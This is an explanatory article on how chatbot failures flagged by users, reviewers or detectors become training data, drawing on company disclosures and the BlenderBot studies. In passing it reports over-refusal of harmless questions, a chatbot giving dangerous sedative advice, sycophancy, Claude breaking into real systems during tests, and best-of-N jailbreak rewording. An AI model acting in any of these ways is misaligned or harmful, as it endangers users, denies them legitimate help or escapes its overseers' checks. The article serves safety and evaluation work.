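# Turning flagged chatbot conversations into refusal and corrected-response training data

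## How a flagged conversation becomes a training example

Companies that run chatbots keep training new versions of the underlying language model after release, partly on conversations in which an earlier version failed. The company finds such a conversation, decides what the model should have said, and trains a later model on the corrected exchange. It remains unsettled who should write the better reply, what it should say, and what a model fails to learn when its safety data comes only from failures that people or software have already caught.

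The process starts with a flag, which marks a conversation that may contain a failure. Users can flag a conversation by pressing a thumbs-down or report button, and human reviewers can flag one after reading it. The other flags come from detectors, which are automated systems that scan conversations in bulk. A detector may be a small classifier trained to recognise one kind of harm, or a large language model given written instructions about what to look for.

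In an invented example, a user writes that they can't sleep and have drunk some wine, and asks how many sleeping pills they can safely take with it. The chatbot gives a specific number and adds that a glass or two of wine makes little difference. That is bad advice. The NHS's *What zopiclone is for*, a British health service guide to one prescription sleeping pill, tells patients not to drink alcohol while taking it, because alcohol can increase the drug's effects, cause breathing problems and make the person very hard to wake. It also tells them never to take more than one dose in a night.

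### The flag

A detector reads the exchange and flags it. The flag usually needs some detail before anyone can act on it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes using the company's chatbot, Claude, as the detector. After each reply, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment records whether the request is potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. For the pill conversation, it might read "dangerous medical advice, high priority, no refusal, gave a sedative dose to a user who had been drinking".

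Anthropic built this detector to find misuse, and most of its fields describe what the user wanted. A flag alone does not show whether the reply was a failure, which requires a separate judgment.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the chatbot has 10 million conversations and 1,000 of them contain a real failure. The detector flags 80% of the real failures (its recall) and 0.1% of the conversations in which nothing went wrong (its false-positive rate).

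| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real failures, is 800 out of 10,799, or about 7%. A reviewer has to open thirteen or fourteen conversations, on average, to find one failure. Nobody reads the 200 failures the detector missed, so they drop out of the process. The company learns the true label only for conversations the detector flagged, which statisticians call selective labels.

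The low precision comes from the rarity of failures more than from any weakness in the detector. In general,

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all conversations that contain a failure, here one in 10,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the same figure in a comparison with medicine: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company adds that useful recall comes at the price of some false positives. Its estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01% of messages, again one in 10,000, and that figure counts messages on the subject, whether or not the model answered them badly.

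The same detector can have high precision at one prevalence and low precision at another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a prevalence of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and reaches a precision of at least 70%. At 8%, the invented detector would pass easily, with a precision of almost 99%. At one in 10,000, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0034% to reach 70% precision, about 29 times lower than its own rate. Zhang and colleagues report results at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms on the invented traffic, though potentially harmful requests are presumably much more common than bad replies.

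If the company wrote a new reply for every flagged conversation, more than nine in ten of its examples would correct a reply that needed no correction. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), whose example comes from market prices, points out that the same rule produces both false and true positives, so the errors in a dataset selected by a detector correlate with the features the detector looks for. Many of the chatbot's false alarms would be sound, careful replies about pills and alcohol, and a model trained on refusals in their place would learn to avoid the subject.

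### Triage

Triage means sorting flagged conversations into false alarms, duplicates and real failures, and deciding which to act on first. It often runs in stages, with a quick, broad search before a careful reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a staged search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training runs, for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

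*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for a customer-service chatbot at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score and looks for passages that show a fault. A long dialogue or a dissatisfied customer can raise the score, but neither is enough to make a case strong evidence. An analyst model then writes up what the customer asked for, what the chatbot did or promised, which rule that broke, and whether the log supports the conclusion. A separate reviewer challenges the write-up and returns one of three verdicts: bad, expected or inconclusive. Only cases confirmed as bad go further. The judging models do not see earlier quality scores or which model wrote the reply, so they cannot base a verdict on a version's reputation.

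Under such a scheme, the pill conversation is labeled bad. A second conversation with the same question, in which the chatbot warned against combining the two, is labeled expected, and the company discards the flag. The company tries to remove names and other personal details before human reviewers open either conversation, but Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that OpenAI has acknowledged that sensitive details can still reach its contractors.

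A confirmed failure may still not originate in the model. Jiang and colleagues check whether a written policy, a tool, the judge or the infrastructure caused it, where feasible by replaying the conversation with one component changed at a time. If the chatbot had looked up a medicine leaflet and the lookup had returned the wrong drug, the lookup would need fixing, and retraining would only teach the model to work around a broken tool. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for retraining small language models from production logs, similarly separates fixable failures from external ones. The system then probes the live model to confirm that a weakness is systematic. For the pills, that could mean asking the current model the question in a dozen different wordings. Some failures get a remedy other than new training examples. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*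 (2025) mentions changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a conversation.

Removing the false alarms leaves 800 real failures, which may be more than a team can repair at once, so the team ranks them by severity and frequency. Suppose 500 of the 800 are refusals of the same harmless question about sharpening kitchen knives, and 30 are variants of the pill question. A company that gives a possible death a weight of 100 and a user's annoyance a weight of 1 scores the pills at 3,000 and the knives at 500, and starts with the pills. Distinct users are a better measure of frequency than conversations, because one person can send the same prompt thirty times. Failures that the detector usually misses will also look rarer than they are.

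Near-identical cases raise the priority of a problem but add little as training examples. At Keeta, a few situations, such as repeated requests for a human agent, kept recurring and needed almost the same repair each time. They would have taken up most of the update, so Jiang and colleagues typically keep at most two examples of each repeated-handoff pattern, at most five of each pattern of formulaic comfort, and all distinct compound errors. Caps like these reduce the 500 knife refusals to a handful and the 30 pill conversations to those that differ in substance, for instance because the user names another drug or has already swallowed the tablets.

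### Choosing the replacement reply

The replacement reply takes the place of the model's bad reply in the training data. Its content should depend on how the model failed.

If the model gave harmful help, such as explaining how to slip a sedative into someone's drink, the replacement is a refusal or a safe completion, which helps as far as the safety rules allow and leaves out the harmful part. If the request was acceptable but the answer was wrong or careless, the replacement is a corrected answer, a full reply with the error fixed. If the model declined a question it should have answered, which researchers call over-refusal, the replacement is an ordinary helpful answer. Detectors that look for harmful text will tend to miss over-refusals because a refusal contains nothing harmful, so flags for them probably have to come from users, reviewers or a detector built for the purpose.

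Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who actively seek harmful output from users who want something harmless that carries a high risk of unintended harm, and gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of the second kind. The pill question appears to be of that kind too. A corrected answer would tell the user not to combine the pills with wine, explain the danger to breathing, and say whom to call after taking too much. Someone thinking of suicide could ask the same question, so a refusal and a safe completion are also candidates.

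Whoever writes the replacement also has to decide where the conversation went wrong. Suppose it continued for six more messages, and near the end the user mentioned having sleep apnoea, one of the conditions for which the NHS warns that zopiclone may be unsuitable. Jiang and colleagues cut each conversation at the model's first wrong reply and drop everything after it from the training input, because a correct reply would have changed what followed. The writer may know what came later but must not use it to make the replacement more specific. Here, the replacement could ask about breathing problems in general but not refer to the apnoea, which the user had not yet mentioned. An independent verifier then checks, among other things, that the replacement fixes the fault and follows the policy in force when the failure occurred.

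### The stored record

The company now has the conversation up to the bad reply, the bad reply and its replacement. It can arrange these in several formats, which determine what kind of training can use them. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for a software library for training language models, lists the training formats in the table below. The test item in the table is used only for measurement.

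| Form of the record | Contents in the pill case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt plus target reply | The user's question; the replacement | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference pair | The user's question; the replacement, marked better; the careless reply, marked worse | Preference training |
| Example for a reward model | The same pair | Training a model that scores replies |
| Single reply with a label | The user's question; the careless reply; the label "bad" | Some preference methods |
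| Test item | The user's question; criteria for a good reply | Checking later models |

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given target replies. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the replacement more probable after the user's question, and it does not use the careless reply. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) notes that the model will replicate the features of the pairs, so a replacement's tone and length can carry over along with its medical content.

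Preference training uses both replies. A preference pair is two replies to the same prompt, one marked better, and direct preference optimization trains the model on such pairs to favour the better reply. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a service that accepts only records ending with the two replies, so a company using it would have to remove everything after them from the pill conversation in any case. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred replies first, so that the model starts closer to the desired behaviour.

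The same pair can instead help train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes new replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model can score replies to questions no reviewer has seen, a pair about sleeping pills may affect how the chatbot talks about painkillers, for better or worse.

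A single labelled reply can serve as a training example without a replacement answer. A thumbs-down on the careless answer is enough to create one, so these examples are easy to collect, but they don't show what the chatbot should have said. By contrast, the Keeta records include the policy in force, a diagnosis of the error and a link to the original case. Jiang and colleagues can turn one such record into a fine-tuning target or a preference pair, as needed.

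### Retraining and the regression test

A company is unlikely to retrain a model for one conversation, so it adds the pill record to a batch of others and trains a candidate model on them. It then tests the candidate on a regression set, a collection of past failures that it keeps out of training, to see whether the new model repeats them.

The separation matters because a model can memorise a reply to one question without being able to handle the next variant of it. In OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, 80% of the example records go to training, 10% to validation during training and 10% to a final test. A random split like this works badly on production failures if duplicates remain. If 29 of the 30 pill conversations are in training and the thirtieth is in the test, the model could pass by recalling the wording. Jiang and colleagues draw their training failures and test cases from separate sources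 and never mix them.

A test item also needs checking before anyone relies on it. *CoArena* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns failed runs by computer-operating agents into tests. The pipeline publishes a test only if the original failure recurs on replay and a reference run passes the grader. Similarly, the grader for the pill question, whether a person or a model, should fail the careless reply and pass the replacement.

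OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes tests of this general kind. One set contains conversations representative of hard cases from production and was built around cases where OpenAI's existing models did not yet reply ideally. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The company also re-tests the model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) that it found in earlier testing periods.

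OpenAI also measures needless refusals of legitimate requests, and the pill item needs a second item to test for them. The NHS advises that people taking zopiclone can eat and drink as usual, apart from alcohol. In the second item, the user can therefore ask whether the pill is safe after a late dinner without wine, and a refusal counts as a failure.

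## What AI companies disclose about their pipelines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described parts of this process in blog posts, safety reports and privacy terms, and leaked documents add some detail about OpenAI. These sources are good evidence that a step exists, but they give little indication of its scale because they do not include the number of training examples that flagged conversations yield. They are also of little use for judging the effect of any one step, because companies change many things between model versions.

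### Flagging, review and retraining

Anthropic's account of its safeguards is most detailed on detection. Several classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect specific kinds of harm, can run at once during a live conversation. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without interfering much with harmless use. Other methods detect harms that no single exchange reveals. One system summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of account-wide problems, such as an automated influence operation. Investigators also use industry reports and monitor forums where bad actors might operate, partly to find patterns that the existing detectors might miss.

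Anthropic says much less about what happens next. It says that when its "evaluation and detection processes" find a problem, the safeguards team can work with the fine-tuning teams on solutions such as updating the reward models during training or changing the system prompt. The statement covers problems found in tests as well as in live conversations, so it does not establish that any user's chat has changed a reward model. Anthropic does not say here how often this work happens or mention replacement replies.

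Anthropic gets some of its ideas about what Claude should say from outside specialists. ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, advises the company on how Claude should respond to people in distress, and Anthropic passes the findings to its training team so that Claude does not simply refuse to engage. Other specialists test the company's policies with difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with one of them, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, to learn when Claude might give outdated information, and then added a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source on voting. Anthropic can thus respond to a known weakness by changing the product without adding to the model's training data.

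The classifiers also affect the stored conversations. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt during the conversation, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from replying. A stored reply may then look acceptable only because of the added instructions, and a reviewer who saw only the reply would find nothing to correct, even though the model might have failed without them.

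OpenAI's account of its October 2025 update to ChatGPT covers more of the pipeline. The update dealt with conversations about mental health emergencies, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI describes five steps: it maps out the types of harm; measures them with tests, real conversations and user research; asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies; retrains the model and changes the product; and measures again to check whether the changes worked.

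The definitions are detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. They describe the properties of sensitive conversations and of ideal and undesired replies. OpenAI uses them to train the model and to track its performance, which keeps training and measurement consistent, but a gap in a taxonomy will affect both. If the guide on delusions left out users who present their beliefs as the plot of a novel, the model would not be trained to handle them and the measured failure rate would not include them.

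In this account, OpenAI uses real conversations to measure risk. It does not say that it turns the flagged ones into training examples, and the clinicians who wrote ideal replies for it may have worked from invented prompts. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is more direct. It describes how OpenAI collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual, gathered additional labelled comparisons, and used the data to train its reward models. So by early 2023, OpenAI was using user flags to help train reward models, at least for factual errors.

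Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, gives the plainest description of a replacement reply. Human reviewers read a subset of chats with Gemini, Google's chatbot, and assess whether the replies were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. They also suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models' future responses. Google's description of the review does not explain how it picks the subset. A subset of flagged chats would leave out every failure that no detector caught, some of which a random subset would include.

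Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Leaked internal documents show contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. A detector built to find dangerous content would probably miss both faults, so human review may catch failures that automated flags don't. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

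### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI deployed an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its taxonomies were 65% to 80% less common than with the 15 August version. The table lists the results by area.

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
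| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Score on difficult test conversations, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Score on the same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages include users who show possible signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT replied badly, and the groups overlap. The 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania, and the suicide figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent. Cox puts ChatGPT's user base at more than 900 million in 2026. At that size, 0.07% would be about 630,000 people a week and 0.15% about 1.35 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop.

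Each test has more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance, explains that the company built these sets around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. The August model's 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled nearly three quarters of its conversations about mental health. OpenAI built the later GPT-6 Astra set the same way.

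Selecting test cases in this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. On a test of only the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better overall. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion would normally be smaller.

OpenAI's results are consistent with some distortion of this kind in two of the three areas. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a 65% fall in live use. For emotional reliance, it fell 94% on the test and about 80% in live use. For suicide and self-harm, the two falls were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in live use. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because hard cases also differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

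The estimates from live use avoid this problem, but they depend on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI notes that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers. If the detection system misses a conversation, a bad reply in it presumably does not count towards the failure rate before or after the update. The 65% fall could then be accurate for the conversations OpenAI can find but too high or too low for the rest.

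The figures also reflect the combined effect of several changes. OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It attributes the improvement on self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model."

Test scores also rose in areas the update did not target. According to the addendum, the share of replies without disallowed content rose from 78.5% to 91.0% on sexual exploitation and from 72.0% to 80.0% on nonviolent wrongdoing, but it fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. Training on conversations about distress may have made the model more careful in general, or the October version may have differed in other ways. To measure the effect of flagged conversations, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training data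 included those conversations. Its published figures contain no such comparison.

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, so the falls of 39% to 52% don't measure the change since August. The clinicians did prefer the newer replies, which is evidence beyond the company's automated grading. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% between August and October, which could be due to chance.

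### What an opt-out leaves in the sample

All three companies let users of their consumer chatbots opt out of having their chats train future models, but all make exceptions for feedback.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If an opted-out user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. This help page does not cover conversations flagged by a detector. OpenAI describes its wider uses of personal data in separate documents, such as its *Europe privacy policy*.

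If Gemini users turn off a setting called Keep activity, Google does not use their chats to improve its AI models unless they submit feedback. Google collects that feedback along with context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google can use it to improve its machine-learning systems. Even with the setting off and no feedback submitted, human reviewers may read chats to protect users and the public, and Google can still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

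Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists safety flags and user feedback as separate reasons it may use a chat to improve its models. *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses safety-flagged chats to better detect violations of its rules and enforce them, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". Even after a user opts out, according to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to improve its internal trust and safety models or advance safety research.

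ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded similar wording in the version of Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. In that version, Anthropic tells users it "will" use flagged or reported conversations for "model improvement" even if they opt out.

These terms leave unclear whether the improved models include the Claude that the public uses. A model for the safeguards team is most naturally a detector. In that case, the flagged conversation about sleeping pills would train a classifier to recognise dangerous advice, but would not train the chatbot to give better advice. But Anthropic's detectors are themselves versions of Claude, and safety research could include training a chatbot on corrected answers. An older, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said more specifically that flagged content, once separated from the user's ID,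 could be used to train both classifiers and "internal generative models". The second term presumably meant models that write text, though not necessarily any that Anthropic released.

Anthropic has also changed its default. According to Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, the company could train on consumer chats from 25 September 2025 unless users turned the setting off. Before that, users had to turn it on. Under the older rules, flagged and reported chats probably made up a large share of the user conversations that Anthropic could train on, with few ordinary ones for comparison. The new default gives it many more ordinary chats, including some failures that nobody flagged.

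The invented chatbot in the previous section had 10 million conversations, including 1,000 real failures, and its detector caught 80% of the failures. Suppose 40% of the conversations come from users who have opted out of training, and failures are equally common among them. If the company's rules let it train on flagged chats despite the opt-out, it can use 320 of this group's 400 failures, along with about 4,000 false alarms. It can't use the 80 failures the detector missed or the group's millions of other unflagged conversations.

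Among the remaining 6 million conversations, the detector misses another 120 failures. The company can train on failures that paid reviewers find in a random sample of unflagged chats, but the reviewers would have to read about 50,000 chats to find one. The results may not apply to users who opted out. If those users ask more often about private matters such as medicines, the sample will contain too few of the kinds of failures they encounter.

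If only the user's own feedback overrides the opt-out, the sample depends on what users notice and choose to report. A user who got bad advice about pills and wine but came to no harm has no obvious reason to complain, and one who got help drugging another person's drink has good reason not to. A user who asked how to sharpen a kitchen knife and was refused may well press thumbs-down. Feedback from opted-out users is therefore likely to contain more over-refusals than dangerous answers. A thumbs-up also allows OpenAI to use the conversation, and a user who gave one for harmful help would mark a bad reply as good.

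Privacy protection can also remove the details that explain a failure. When users allow Anthropic to train on their chats, the company separates the chats from user IDs and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A filter that removed the names of a user's medicines could make the chatbot's bad advice look harmless.

### How long the conversations last

Time limits on storing conversations determine which past failures a company can revisit when it has a better detector or a new policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets different limits for conversations and their classifier scores, and Google's limits depend on whether a person reviewed the chat.

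| Company | Material | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats flagged as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | Safety classifier scores for those chats | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Conversations attached to user feedback | 5 years |
| Anthropic | De-identified chats in training pipelines, with the user's permission | Up to 5 years |
| Anthropic | Chats that the user deletes | Removed from storage within 30 days |
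| Google | Chats and feedback that people have reviewed | Up to 3 years |
| Google | Temporary chats, and chats with Keep activity off | 72 hours |

Under Anthropic's retention limits, the company may still have a conversation's high harm score from a classifier after three years, but may no longer have the text. It could count such cases, but not check whether the classifier was right or write a new reply. The same limits apply to a regression set built from flagged chats, although Anthropic allows itself to keep anonymised or de-identified data longer for research and statistics.

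A detector's mistakes also affect which chats remain stored. If a user deletes two chats that both contain bad medical advice, and a detector has flagged only one as a policy violation, Anthropic may keep that one for two years but deletes the other within a month. A better detector built the following year could not find the unflagged chat. Google's 72-hour limit has a similar effect for users who have turned Keep activity off, unless they have submitted feedback. But if a person has already reviewed a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it.

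Deletion and opt-outs also have little effect on existing models. When a person opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training, but the data remains in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

### Business traffic

Many conversations with these models take place through business products, where the rules are stricter. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other companies build the models into their own software. Customers can choose to share feedback, test data or API traffic, which OpenAI uses to measure model quality and inform later training. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

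OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* notes that OpenAI may still keep images for manual review and reporting if they are flagged as potential child sexual abuse material.

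Anthropic limited this kind of arrangement in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required customers who had previously stored nothing to accept 30 days of retention to use its most capable models. The company argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open content that the automated systems flag. If a customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays with that provider.

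Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found data retention hard to accept. Anthropic then designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep the data in cloud storage they control. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff can decide what to do. The design requires no human review by Anthropic. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November.

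OpenAI is previewing a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, which sends the company limited safety signals. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), OpenAI may ask the customer for more context after receiving a signal, and the customer can choose whether to share its data.

A signal of this kind can show that a problem exists, but it does not contain the user's question or the model's reply, so the developer cannot turn it directly into a training example. The developer would have to write similar conversations from scratch or ask the customer for the original. Anthropic says its monitoring looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. If a pharmacy ran a chatbot under these arrangements and it gave the bad advice about pills and wine, the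 monitoring would probably not flag the reply. The pharmacy might find the mistake itself, but the conversation could enter the developer's training data only if the pharmacy agreed to share it.

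## Research chatbots retrained on user feedback: the BlenderBot studies

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) and their academic partners published training figures for a series of experimental chatbots. The company accounts lack such figures. The chatbots mostly made small talk and are long obsolete, but the papers describe the whole process from a user's complaint to a retrained model, with measurements along the way.

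### A chatbot that asked for corrections

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described a "self-feeding" chatbot that asked for help when its user seemed unhappy. A satisfaction classifier scored the conversation after each user message. If the score fell below 0.5, the chatbot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the user's answer became a training example. Otherwise, the user's message became an example of something the chatbot could say. Imitating users works in small talk, where both sides play the same role, but an assistant trained this way would learn to make requests instead of answering them.

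The satisfaction classifier found 84% of the chatbot's mistakes with 84% precision after training on only 1,000 rated examples. Another method was to ask for help whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say next. This could catch nearly all the mistakes, but only at 39% precision, partly because small talk often allows several good replies.

The chatbot chose its replies from a set of existing ones, and the main test measured how often it ranked the right reply first out of 20. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it did so 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 corrections and 60,000 user messages for it to imitate raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 of the human examples instead of 20,000, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

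Training the chatbot on 20,000 corrections helped about as much as training it to imitate 60,000 user messages, although only 53% of the corrections were replies it could have used word for word. Many of the others were suggestions or instructions, such as telling the chatbot to answer the question about having children. Training on the chatbot's own replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the classifier had scored those replies as satisfactory.

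The users in this study were crowdworkers paid to chat. Members of the public have less reason to answer when a chatbot asks what it should have said.

### JUICER: generating the corrections

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, report that users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 5–6% of the messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022. Their method, JUICER, tries to get more out of sparse ratings in four steps:

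1. Train two helper models on the replies that people have rated or corrected. A satisfaction classifier learns to tell good replies from bad ones, and a reply corrector learns to turn a bad reply into a good one with the help of the user's complaint.
2. Run the classifier over the unrated replies, so that every reply has a label.
3. Generate 60 candidate corrections for each bad reply, score them with the classifier and keep the best one. If the classifier rejects all 60, skip the case.
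4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

In an example from the BlenderBot 3 deployment, a user asked how to make the best pizza, and the chatbot described a pizza expo in Las Vegas. The user complained that this did not answer the question. The corrector then wrote a reply about fresh ingredients and good toppings.

Shi and colleagues developed the method on about 39,000 chatbot replies from conversations with crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had rated every reply, so the researchers hid 80% of the training labels to imitate a real deployment, but they kept the written complaints.

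These complaints made the classifier far more accurate. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad replies) was about 75% with only the conversation and the chatbot's reply as input, and about 95% when the user's next message was included. On 923 replies from the public deployment, including that message raised balanced accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%, where guessing would score 50%. The crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong with each bad reply, so their next message often revealed that the reply was bad, whereas ordinary users can just change the subject. The classifier also wasn't trained on the deployment data, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

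The classifier accepted at least one candidate correction for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies. This high rate is limited evidence that the corrections were good, because no user had reacted to the candidates, so the classifier scored them without the information that made it accurate. Sixty attempts also gave poor corrections many chances to score highly by mistake.

Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained chatbots, all of which started from the older BlenderBot 2:

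| Training | Replies rated good | Overall rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None on this feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human-written corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER, without selecting correctable cases | 41.4% | 3.08 |
| JUICER, with training against bad replies | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| Best method with access to all the labels | 47.0% | 3.38 |

Training on the human-written corrections alone produced most of JUICER's gain over the original chatbot. Using the bad replies as examples of what to avoid added another 3.6 percentage points and was the only change to JUICER that clearly raised the overall rating. Crowdworkers did not test a version without the machine-written corrections. Removing those corrections lowered an automatic score for word overlap with human-written replies from 18.5 to 17.9 on unfamiliar topics, so they seem to have helped a little.

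The table also covers an attempt to choose better training cases. A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a failure but gives no hint of the right reply. Shi and colleagues therefore compared each complaint with the chatbot's next message in the original conversation. They took similarity between the two as a sign that a model could use the complaint, and called such cases correctable. JUICER normally trains only on correctable cases, about 62% of the total. Training on all cases instead made almost no difference.

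### What BlenderBot 3's users reported

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot's public version collected feedback from adults in the United States. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. A safety classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's planned reply, and if either seemed unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

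*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 of these conversations. About 31% of users rated at least one message, but the ratings covered only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers also had three crowdworkers judge each reply in a sample and took the majority view.

| User's rating | Replies that crowdworkers rated good |
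|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the replies that users had disliked, weighted by the number of flags of each kind. If the crowdworkers were right, users flagged only about 6% of the bad replies. A thumbs-down is therefore not a reliable label by itself, although a crowdworker may miss a fault that was obvious to the person who asked the question.

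An earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, on a smaller version of the chatbot, looks more favourable. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes. However, the researchers counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement with users more likely.

### Retraining on the feedback: BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the feedback to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a reward model on about 94,000 user ratings, and it distinguished good replies from bad with 80.7% accuracy. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker ratings instead raised accuracy to 88.8%. Combining the two sets raised it only slightly further, to 89.2%, although the test used crowdworkers' judgments, which favours a model trained on crowdworker ratings.

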